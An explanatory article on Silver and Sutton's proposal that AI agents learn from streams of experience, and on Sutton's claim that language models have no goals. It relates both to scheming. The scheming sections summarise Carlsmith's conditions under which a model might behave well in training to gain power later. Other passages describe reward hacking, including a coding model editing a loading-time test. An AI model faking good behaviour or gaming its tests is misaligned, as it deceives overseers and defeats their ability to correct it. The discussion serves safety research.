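# The era-of-experience program and the claim that language models lack real goals

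## What are reinforcement learning, language-model training and scheming?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Developers first train large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text that people wrote, and then apply reinforcement learning. Scheming means behaving well during training or testing in order to later pursue a goal the developers did not intend. AI safety researchers discuss it as a danger for both kinds of system.

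Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, and David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, they proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. Sutton also argues that language models have no goals. A system needs a goal in order to scheme for it, so his criticism of how language models learn also bears on how dangerous they are.

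### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, or into probabilities for several possible actions. Learning changes the policy so that the agent gets more reward.

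An observation rarely shows the whole state of the environment. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same image of a door could come from many places in the maze, and the best action may differ from place to place. So the agent has to estimate where it is and update that estimate after every observation. It may also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions.

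Nothing in the mathematics fixes what the reward should be. Sutton made this point in September 2025 to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*: for a chess player the reward is winning the game, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. Whatever the reward is, an agent that always grabbed the largest one on offer at the moment would do badly at most tasks. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of future rewards, each weighted by a power of a number called gamma:

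Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Gamma, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example gamma is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 and one that is 17 steps away counts for 0.84. The agent therefore does better by taking the shorter route. With gamma at 0, only the immediate reward counts. A gamma below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the interaction never ends. With gamma at 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. Gamma can also be read as a horizon, because 1 − gamma behaves like the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A gamma of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

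Some tasks come in episodes, which are bounded stretches of interaction after which the system starts afresh. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a conversation with a chatbot. Other tasks may go on indefinitely, and theorists then often replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step. Silver and Sutton call the unending case a stream, a single sequence of observations, actions and rewards that lasts as long as the agent does.

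### How a late win reinforces an early move

In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, perhaps forty moves after the decision that won it, so the agent needs a way to work out which moves led to the reward. Reinforcement learning handles this with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and gamma is 1, the value of a position is the estimated probability of winning from it.

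One could wait until the game is over and then correct the estimate for every position that came up. Temporal-difference learning, the method for which Sutton is best known, corrects each estimate one step later. It relies on a property of the return: the return from now on equals the immediate reward plus gamma times the return from the next step on. The values of two successive positions ought to fit together in the same way. Where they don't, the algorithm moves the earlier estimate part of the way towards the later one:

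V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier situation, s′ the one that followed, r the reward in between, and α the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a position has the value 0.5 and the next position has the value 0.7. No reward came in between, gamma is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, a tenth of the gap is 0.02, and the new value is 0.52. The step is small because one game is weak evidence; the opponent may have blundered. If the position one move further back also stood at 0.5, the next game that passes through both will compare it with 0.52 and raise it to 0.502. Over many thousands of games, wins raise the values of the opening positions that led to them.

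Patel asked Sutton how a system could learn from a reward that arrives once in ten years, as when a founder sells a company. Sutton answered with an example from chess. Taking an opponent's piece earns no reward in itself, but the value function then predicts a higher chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. On his account, the founder's case works the same way. Progress raises the estimated chance of success, and the rise reinforces the steps that produced it. The difference between successive estimates corrects the value function and adjusts the policy.

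A value function that predicts the final result can rate a position higher even when it leaves the agent with fewer pieces, so the agent doesn't simply try to win as many pieces as possible. Sutton admired how AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, gives up material for a better position even when the benefit comes much later.

### How developers make a language model

Training a language model begins with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network enormous quantities of text and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives high probability to the word or word fragment (the "token") that comes next. This task is called next-token prediction. The text already exists, so the network's predictions do not affect the text it receives next. The resulting system can continue almost any document plausibly, but it may well continue a question with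 more questions instead of an answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned such systems into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made the method standard. In it, researchers had people mark the better of several outputs and used these preferences as the reward signal to fine-tune GPT-3. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3, but graders found their answers more appropriate and more reliable in following explicit constraints. People cannot grade every output in a training run, so a second network usually learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. In both cases, the reward is based on people's opinions of an answer before anyone has acted on it.

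The vocabulary of agents also applies to language models, though imperfectly. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, treats the model as the agent, and the prompt plus everything the model has written so far as the state. An action can be a token, a step of reasoning or a complete solution. The environment is harder to define. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it more as the framework through which the model gets feedback than as a physical or virtual space, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes set-ups in which a language model also generates the environment's responses and rewards.

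How much of the reinforcement-learning framework applies to training a language model depends on what counts as an action. If the action is a whole answer and a grader scores it once, the episode is one step long and there is no later reward to discount. Murphy calls a task a contextual bandit if actions affect the reward but not what the agent faces next, and training a chatbot on single graded answers comes close to this. The description doesn't fit a model that spends an hour editing files, running programs and reading error messages, because each action changes what the model sees next.

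That second kind of training has grown with reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a program passes its tests, a final number matches the correct answer, or a proof checker accepts a proof. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and, by Silver and Sutton's account, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proving system. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the time Patel interviewed Sutton, he could point to language models with gold-medal scores. Silver and Sutton describe a similar shift in coding, where models first copied human examples of tool use and then learned increasingly from running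 code and observing the result.

### Three meanings of "goal"

People in this debate use the word "goal" for at least three things, which causes much of the confusion. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a system to improve, such as the accuracy of its predictions or the share of tests it passes. The pursued goal is an outcome that the system chooses actions to bring about. The task stated in a prompt is a piece of text, such as a request to make a login page load faster.

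A coding model that was rewarded in training for passing tests may respond to that request by steering towards a faster page. It may instead steer towards whatever makes the tests pass, in which case it might edit the test that measures loading time. Or it may reproduce a familiar pattern of edits without steering towards anything. All three could produce the same code on an easy job, so only unusual cases would distinguish them. An observer can read the training objective and the prompt, but has to infer the pursued goal from behaviour or from the network's internals.

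Reinforcement learning has a formal counterpart to the prompt. What Murphy calls a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), takes a goal g as input alongside the state s, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches g. Given a different g, the same policy heads towards a different goal. This setup defines what training rewards, but it doesn't determine what the trained network will steer towards in situations that training never covered.

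Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, draws a related distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a thorough treatment of scheming. His "specified goal" is roughly the goal that the training process would reward across a wide range of hypothetical situations. If training would reward a model for getting gold coins in all of them, then getting gold coins is the specified goal, even if the model ends up pursuing something else. He admits that it isn't always clear what counts as the specified goal.

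Two kinds of failure follow from these gaps. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. For example, a chess agent rewarded for captures might collect pieces while losing the game. Goal misgeneralisation is learning a goal that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. In one example, every gold coin in training lay at the end of a corridor, and the system learned to run to the ends of corridors. Carlsmith insists that goal misgeneralisation alone is not scheming; the system in the corridor example has the wrong goal but does not hide anything.

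### What scheming requires

Carlsmith says an AI is "playing the training game" if it understands its training process and aims at reward within the episode. He calls it a "schemer" only if it does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

The model needs situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used. Carlsmith expects advanced systems that work on the live internet to have this knowledge by default, because it is useful there and easy to get.

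The model also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training actively pressures the model to optimise, which may differ from what engineers call an episode. If a company treats each conversation as one episode but rewards its chatbot when the user comes back a week later, the pressure covers the whole week, and so does the episode in Carlsmith's sense. He cites 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents optimised across episodes even though their training appeared short-sighted.

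A long-range goal might arise by accident, since goals do not obviously come with time limits, and a model whose goal has no limit may perform well enough in training to keep it. But training penalises a long-range goal whenever it leads the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. Training might also push a model towards such a goal because schemers score well. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that this would have to happen through tiny changes to the weights, each of which improves the reward, but he doesn't rule it out. He thinks long-range goals are more likely in models trained on long-range tasks, such as making money for a company over a year.

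The last condition is a reason to think that behaving well now will serve the model's goal later. In the usual story, the model performs well so that training will leave its goal alone, then acts on the goal once it has more power. This strategy makes sense only if good performance really protects the goal and the goal is likely enough to gain enough power later to justify the wait. Carlsmith finds neither point obvious. Training keeps changing the model's weights even while it performs well, and its goals may change with them.

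Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 25 per cent applies only to a somewhat better than human model that is already goal-directed and situationally aware, and that developers have trained by ordinary pretraining and human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says the number is a gut estimate. He also thinks that models other than schemers can deceive, since a model that cares only about reward in the current episode can fake good behaviour too, especially if the episode is long. He worries more about schemers because they would have the strongest motive to avoid detection and might work against safety research at an early stage.

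The three conditions rest on an assumption Carlsmith makes throughout, that the systems in question are goal-directed. By this he means that they make plans based on models of the world and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. He says the assumption is not innocuous, and he treats the debate about it separately from the debate about scheming. He expects goal-directed systems mainly because he thinks goal-directedness is likely to be very useful for complex tasks.

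Sutton says that language models don't have goals, and he considers this a defect that learning from experience would fix. Patel replies that reinforcement learning already gives them goals, which Sutton concedes "in some way" for mathematics. Scheming requires goals, so if Sutton is right, learning from experience would give language models something they need for scheming and now lack. If Patel is right, they may already have it.

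## What does the era-of-experience program propose?

Silver and Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short position paper without experiments, as a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They describe an agent that would differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways. It would learn over one long stream of interaction instead of in short conversations, and it would act and observe through more channels than dialogue. Its rewards would depend on the effects of its actions. It would also plan with a model of those effects, whereas language models imitate how people reason in writing.

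### The case against relying on human data

Silver and Sutton want such an agent because they think human data cannot take AI much further, for two reasons. First, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Second, people can only write down what they know. Human data doesn't include theorems that nobody has thought of, so a system that learns only to reproduce that data may become competent at many things without surpassing the people who produced it.

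Silver and Sutton describe progress from imitation alone as "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of the slowdown. Their case depends more on the limit of what people know, which would apply even if the supply of text were endless. This argument also has a gap, since a system that has read every paper in two fields may connect findings that no specialist in either field had put together. Silver and Sutton allow for this, and claim only that imitation by itself probably can't reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

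The era-of-experience program proposes replacing human data with data that improves as the agent improves. A fixed procedure for generating practice problems would not work, because a strong agent would soon outgrow it. Self-play in chess has the required property because the agent plays against itself, so its opponent gets stronger at the same rate as it does.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started from. Because a proof checker checked each attempt, the system could move far from existing mathematics and still detect its errors. They credit this for AlphaProof's lead over methods that relied more on human work, and add that its proofs look quite different from those of human mathematicians. They also quote researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who found that a language model developed problem-solving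 strategies for informal mathematics when they rewarded it for results without teaching it how to get them.

AlphaProof supports part of the proposal well, because it shows that a system can generate a thousand times as much experience as humans supplied and that the extra experience is useful. But mathematics is unusually easy to learn from, since an attempt takes only computing time and the result can be checked exactly. Sutton described another advantage in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview with him and his former student Javed by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In games and formal mathematics, he said, people already know how each move changes the state, so the agent doesn't need to learn it. An agent that gives health advice would have to learn what effects its advice has.

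Silver and Sutton describe an earlier "era of simulation", when systems that learned by trial and error matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II, and managed the cooling of data centres. These were all closed problems with one precisely defined reward, and the methods did not carry over to open-ended ones. Most of the field then moved to language models for their breadth. Silver and Sutton think this move lost the ability of a system like AlphaZero to discover strategies that no person had taught it, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

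### From conversations to streams

In April 2025, language models mostly worked in short exchanges. A user asked something, the model answered, perhaps after some reasoning or tool use, and little or nothing carried over to the next exchange. The model also aimed only at results within the exchange. Silver and Sutton contrast this with a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices. Over many months, it would monitor the user's sleep, activity and diet, track which of its suggestions had worked, and change its advice. A single step might not help the user at first, or might even set them back for a while, and still be right because of what it led to later. Silver and Sutton also imagine a language tutor that follows a student for years and a science agent that spends a long time looking for a new material.

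By late 2026, language models could use much more past information. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that several models have context windows (the text they can consider at once) of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels. Developers also connect models to external stores from which they can retrieve documents or notes. Sequoia's Sonya Huang suggested to Sutton that assistants that remember their users are already learning, and he answered that their weights never change. Javed accepted that new context changes the model's state, but he thought the model itself learned nothing from it.

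Javed allowed for exceptions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates the model behind its autocomplete feature based on its users' behaviour. As he understands it, Cursor pools data from thousands or millions of people and then makes one update. This improves the shared model, but a single user can't teach their own copy something specific.

Sutton's demand that learning change the weights is stricter than the standard in the chapter he wrote with Silver, where a footnote lets a reinforcement learner adapt by any means, including within the context. By that standard, an assistant that reads in its notes that an approach failed in January and tries another in March is already learning from experience. The practical question is how much an assistant can learn through notes. Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are, and at first can't walk.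 Over two or three years, some of them learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written reminder would hardly achieve that, because they have to rebuild the skill from its foundations, but many office tasks require much less relearning.

Streams also matter for scheming. One of Carlsmith's conditions for scheming is that the model has a goal extending beyond the period over which training rewards it. An agent with only one unending episode can acquire long-range goals without any accident of training, because its training rewards long-range success.

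### Acting through more than dialogue

Animals speak or call with the same muscles they use for everything else, whereas language models at first could only exchange text with a person. This had started to change by April 2025. Besides the coding models that learned from running their programs, Silver and Sutton point to prototypes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could operate a computer through the screen, as a person does.

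Silver and Sutton expect agents to act both through ordinary user interfaces, which make it easy for a person to follow along and help, and directly through code, which suits an agent working alone. Agents could also use physical equipment through digital connections. For example, a scientific agent could monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

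Mainstream developers have followed this part of the program further than the others. David Li, co-founder of the start-up Induction Labs, says in IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* that the industry is right to be moving towards agents and reinforcement learning, but he objects that people still build the environments in which the agents learn. Researchers define the tasks, arrange them in order of difficulty and decide what counts as success, and they may have to do it all again for a new skill. So a language model of late 2026 may act a great deal during training, but mostly in environments built for it, whereas Silver and Sutton have in mind an agent that explores the world it will work in.

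### Rewards that arrive after the action

Suppose an assistant proposes a cake recipe. An expert baker can read the recipe and score it, or someone can bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the baker's score a human prejudgement. The eater's report is a grounded reward, even though it also comes from a person, because it measures a consequence of following the recipe. By the same test, they count a user's report of fatigue after exercise or pain from a headache as grounded. Most of their examples don't need a person's report: resting heart rate for a health agent, exam results for a language tutor, tensile strength for an agent looking for stronger materials, and measured carbon dioxide for a climate agent.

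Language models in April 2025 typically learned from prejudgements. Silver and Sutton say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. The ceiling is real, but it may be higher than the phrase suggests, because it depends on what raters can recognise as good, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

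Since then, developers have relied more on rewards that a computer can check. When a program passes its tests, the reward comes from running the program, so it fits the definition of a grounded reward. But as Li points out, people write these checks too. The reward is grounded in a small artificial world, and it is only as informative as the tests they include.

A drawback of signals from the wider world is that they come slowly. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, while a health agent that gets one informative measure of a user's fitness each month collects only twelve a year from that user. A value function shortens the wait for feedback, and a company could pool what many agents learn, but Silver and Sutton concede that some experience, such as that from drug trials, cannot be hurried.

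An agent that pursued one fixed signal would make a poor general assistant. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" therefore sketches a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit each user's request.

### Planning with a world model

By April 2025 the strongest language models reasoned in writing before they answered. Developers had trained them to imitate human reasoning, or had reinforced chains of thought that ended in the right answer. Silver and Sutton accept that a model that can keep adding to its own text could in principle carry out any computation, but they doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thinking. They expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find better mediums, though these may be harder for people to interpret.

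Their more important objection is that an agent that imitates human thought also imitates its mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. An agent that can't do the same, they write, becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already believe. History supports their claim that experiments are necessary, but it gives less support to the claim that agents need to leave human thought behind, since the scientists who overturned Newtonian mechanics had learned it first.

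The program's proposed remedy is a world model. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the agent would predict how each suggestion would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. It would then choose the suggestion with the better predicted result, observe what happened, and correct the model. The agent could still use language-model reasoning, for instance to propose the options or simulate their effects.

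Sutton told Sequoia that his field has not yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because MuZero, a DeepMind system that Silver helped build, learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it. The chapter cites the MuZero paper. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system discovers for itself. A model that predicts the next frame or move is of little use for planning a journey to another city, where the useful steps are things like getting to the airport.

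Some work in 2026 moves in this direction. Induction Labs let a model explore computer terminals and, at that stage of training, used only this self-generated experience to build a model that predicts how a terminal will respond. The company claims that its model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of terminal simulation. However, a terminal is far more regular than a person's health, and an agent would still have to plan well with the model's predictions.

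### Where the ideas come from

The suspicion of human knowledge goes back to Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, its thesis is that the largest advances in AI came from machines with little built-in knowledge and a great deal of computing power, while researchers who built their own intuitions into their programs eventually lost. Sutton says he had in mind decades of experience, above all with earlier symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote rules and facts by hand. He accepts complicated algorithms as long as they improve with more computation, as search and learning do.

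Sutton thinks language models partly follow the essay's advice and partly go against it. By learning from the internet, they turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, as the essay recommends. But the internet is finite and people wrote it, so he expects the models' dependence on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. According to The Tech (2026), he told a lecture audience that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will eventually supersede them. The essay gives him a reason to expect that it will, but not proof.

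The program's ambition comes from "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, which hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. Silver and Sutton use this to argue that an agent that optimised even a single signal well enough might become broadly competent, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. For example, an agent rewarded only for a shop's profit would have to forecast demand, bargain with suppliers and placate customers. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much experience this would take. It also covers rewards based on human feedback, as Silver and Sutton note, so it gives no reason by itself to prefer grounded rewards. That preference rests on the argument about the raters' ceiling.

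The big world hypothesis, on which Javed wrote a paper, explains why an agent should never stop learning. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't hold full models of each other, let alone of everything else. Any agent must therefore use approximations, and it does best with one that suits the part of the world it is currently in. When it moves or that part changes, it has to learn again.

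Sutton and Javed therefore argue against synthetic data, which many developers hope will make up for the shortage of human text. Javed imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation. To generate the right training data, a company would first need experts who had worked out how such a drone should fly. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. Sutton adds that a simulator can produce only a small world because it is a small program. Huang objects that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust the result to real roads, apparently with success. Javed replies that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they departed from reality. He accepts simulation as long as the agent learns the simulator from its own experience and can correct it.

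His reply explains why simulation is expensive, but not why it should fail. A company with enough engineers can still get a useful car. The hypothesis is more persuasive about tasks that are too particular to simulate, such as learning the habits of one household. An agent with fixed knowledge will encounter things it does not know. Whether it must then change its weights or can manage with notes and a long context depends on how much those things differ from what it already knows.

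### Why neural networks have trouble learning for life

One technical reason developers freeze a language model's weights before release is catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns from one new example at a time, each update changes weights that the network also uses for other things, and old knowledge deteriorates. Developers usually guard against this by training on many varied examples at once, so that no single one dominates. Mahmood (2025), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reinforcement learning with deep networks has also worked this way, with the system storing past experience and learning from small batches of it. Older methods, such as classic temporal-difference learning, learned from each observation as it arrived and then discarded it, but they used linear functions or trained only the last layer of a network, on top of fixed features.

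An agent with a single stream can't average over thousands of users. For forgetting, Sutton's remedy is to give every weight its own step size. In ordinary training one step size, or a simple rule, governs the whole network. In his scheme the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ

where wᵢ is one weight, gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and αᵢ is the step size that belongs to that weight alone. Suppose a new example gives two weights the same slope of 1. If the first has a step size of 0.1 and the second 0.0001, the first moves a thousand times as far. The second could hold something the network has relied on for years, and one odd example would barely disturb it. The network has to learn the step sizes as well. One way is to raise a weight's step size while successive corrections keep pushing it in the same direction, and to lower it when they keep reversing.

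Small step sizes protect old knowledge, but a network can also lose its ability to learn new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. Training starts from random weights, which give the network a variety of half-formed features, some of them worth developing. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight should change, improves existing features but does not add new random ones. Sutton says that after long training the variety "gets used up".

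Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, runs ordinary backpropagation and also keeps introducing units with fresh random weights. Training then tests these units by building up the ones that help and leaving the rest unimportant. Sutton calls this "generate and test", and he sees it as a way to make discoveries that the small steps of gradient descent would miss.

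The two remedies address different failures, though the interview tends to treat them as one. New units keep a network able to learn but don't directly preserve what it already knows. When Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", he is relying on the step sizes to preserve that knowledge. He hopes to combine the two methods within the next couple of years, so his claim is a forecast about large systems. Javed thinks it would be a mistake to apply the new algorithms to an existing language model. A network has to learn its step sizes together with its knowledge, so a developer would need to train a new model from scratch.

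### From a four-part agent to OaK

Sutton's general design for an agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that turns the history of observations into a usable picture of the present state, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relied less on these parts because, in Sutton and Silver's view, human graders took the place of a value function, prior knowledge from text reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a world model.

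OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", is his plan for an agent that develops all four parts throughout its life. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. To create an abstraction, the agent picks out a feature of its experience that seems important, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, and learns an "option" that does so. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches the door. The agent then learns a model of where the option leads, so it can plan in steps like "go to the door" instead of single muscle movements. By building options on other options, it could in principle plan a flight to another city. Javed compares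 the process to elite athletes developing private concepts for specific movements, some of which never get a name.

An OaK agent would set its own goals, which nobody had written down, beneath the main goal of getting reward. How the agent should choose good features and discard useless ones is still an open problem. When Sutton presented the design, he marked several parts as needing reliable continual learning first, and said that for one part he had many ideas but no specific proposal. He had set out the route in 2022 in the twelve-step Alberta Plan. He considers its second step, continual learning in deep networks, nearly the most important because so many later steps depend on it.

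### Who is building such agents

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that the Canadian entrepreneur Geordie Rose had set up two months earlier. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round in Europe up to then, at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, observed that the company had no product.

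In September, Ineffable added six cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of these had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. The two who did not come from DeepMind are Alexandre Laterre, formerly head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham, a former partner at one of Ineffable's first investors.

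The company's plan goes further than the chapter. Silver wants a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin, his investors at Sequoia, add in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will do so without pre-training. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and the chapter presents the era of experience as a way to keep the breadth that human data brought. An agent without pre-training would have to learn that breadth from experience too.

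Sutton and Javed take a milder position on pre-training. Javed doesn't mind how much of it a model gets, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. The two left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in July 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton's view that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs a thorough reworking. Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

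Javed admits that this is impossible today, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He estimates that it will take five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives about a hundredfold improvement in ten years but only about tenfold in five. It also assumes that the right algorithm could already run such an agent on 2,000 watts, which nobody has demonstrated.

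Oak Lab intends to stay small, with perhaps ten or fifteen people at first. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks the large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. Neither company appears to have published results from an agent that learns over a long stream.

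## Why does Sutton say that language models have no goals and no ground truth?

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is about how far human data can take AI. In his interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton raised a more basic objection to language models. He said that they have no goals, and that without a goal nothing they say can be right or wrong. His points came up out of order in the conversation, but they fit together like this:

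1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton takes this definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.
2. A goal must concern changing the world.
3. A language model predicts tokens, and its predictions do not influence which tokens come.
4. A language model therefore has no goal, and so it is not intelligent.
5. An action is right because it serves a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward.
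6. Without a goal, a language model has no right thing to say. Its answers have no ground truth, meaning no independent standard of correctness.
7. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth, which a learner can later check.
8. What a language model absorbs from text is therefore not prior knowledge, and it is the wrong starting point for an agent that learns from experience.

For Sutton, an answer is right or wrong only relative to a goal, such as getting a carpet clean. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of the carpet. People have recommended salt, soda water and white wine. In pretraining, the network learns how likely each suggestion is to appear in text, but not which one works. An agent with the goal of a clean carpet could try all three and find out.

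### Whether intelligence needs a goal

McCarthy defines intelligence as an ability, and one can have an ability without wanting to use it. A locksmith can open a safe whether or not she wants what is inside. To conclude that intelligence requires having goals, Sutton adds that a system without them is just "a behaving system", but McCarthy's definition doesn't require this.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a critical reply to the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*. In the comments, one reader wrote that the goals need not be the agent's own, since an intelligent servant can achieve someone else's. Another pointed out that bacteria seek food and avoid hazards without having any intelligence. This shows that goals are not sufficient for intelligence, which is compatible with Sutton's claim that they are necessary. In a third comment, a reader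 challenged Sutton more directly, arguing that a system that only reduces its prediction errors, with no reward, still has to compress its data and learns powerful abstractions by doing so.

Mowshowitz finds it reasonable to think that an agent that learns continually from the real world might be a better approach to AI, but he calls it absurd to say that language models are not intelligent and have no goals. He compares Sutton's position to essentialism, in which critics insist that a model can never do something even after someone has shown it doing it. The comparison is fair for the word "intelligent", because under McCarthy's definition, which Sutton uses, no performance could count as intelligence if the system had no goal. But a system that pursued a hidden goal would be just as dangerous if nobody called it intelligent, so the important question for scheming is whether language models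 have goals. Sutton's argument on that question doesn't depend on McCarthy's definition.

### Tokens that arrive and tokens that the model writes

When Sutton asked what a language model's goal was, Patel answered that it was next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this is not a goal because it doesn't change the world, and that a system that only predicts accurately isn't trying to bring anything about. Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world.

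Both of them were talking about the training objective, which doesn't settle what the trained network will steer towards when someone later uses it.

Sutton also described tokens in two incompatible ways. Patel had suggested that a language model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, something the model should say, and not what the world gives back. Less than a minute later, to show that the model has no goal, he said that tokens "come at you" and that predicting them doesn't influence them. Each description is accurate for a different phase of a model's life:

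| Phase | Does the model's output affect what it sees next? | Do the results change its weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No, the text already exists | Yes, after every batch of predictions |
| Reinforcement learning on single graded answers | Only through its own earlier words | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools | Yes, each action changes what comes back | Yes |
| Ordinary use | Yes, through its own words and the replies of users and programs | Usually not |

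This suggests a better version of Sutton's argument. A model that has only been pretrained never learns from the results of its actions, because it doesn't act during pretraining and its weights don't change when it acts in ordinary use. The claim that a model's predictions don't influence what it receives next is therefore true only of pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use a great deal, does train models on the results of their actions.

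### The goal of finding a proof

Patel therefore asked about reinforcement learning on top of language models. He said that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting math problems right, and asked why developers couldn't extend this to other domains. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences, whereas in the empirical world it has to learn them. He granted that in mathematics models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that they are in some way given that goal.

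Sutton's concession that finding a proof can be a goal is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a goal must concern changing the world. Finding a proof changes nothing outside the computer except what is written down. If it still counts as a goal, then so should getting a program to pass its tests or winning a simulated negotiation. Sutton distinguishes between working out consequences and learning them, but that difference affects how well a system can achieve a goal, not whether it has one. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning even though the rules specify exactly what each move does.

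But the concession also doesn't prove Patel's point. Developers give the model a goal by rewarding correct solutions, which makes them the training objective. As with the coding model and the login page, the model could win a medal by steering towards a proof or by reproducing habits of reasoning that earned reward in training. Patel infers the goal from the medal, much as Sutton infers the absence of a goal from next-token prediction. Only experiments on models after reinforcement learning could distinguish the two explanations for the medal.

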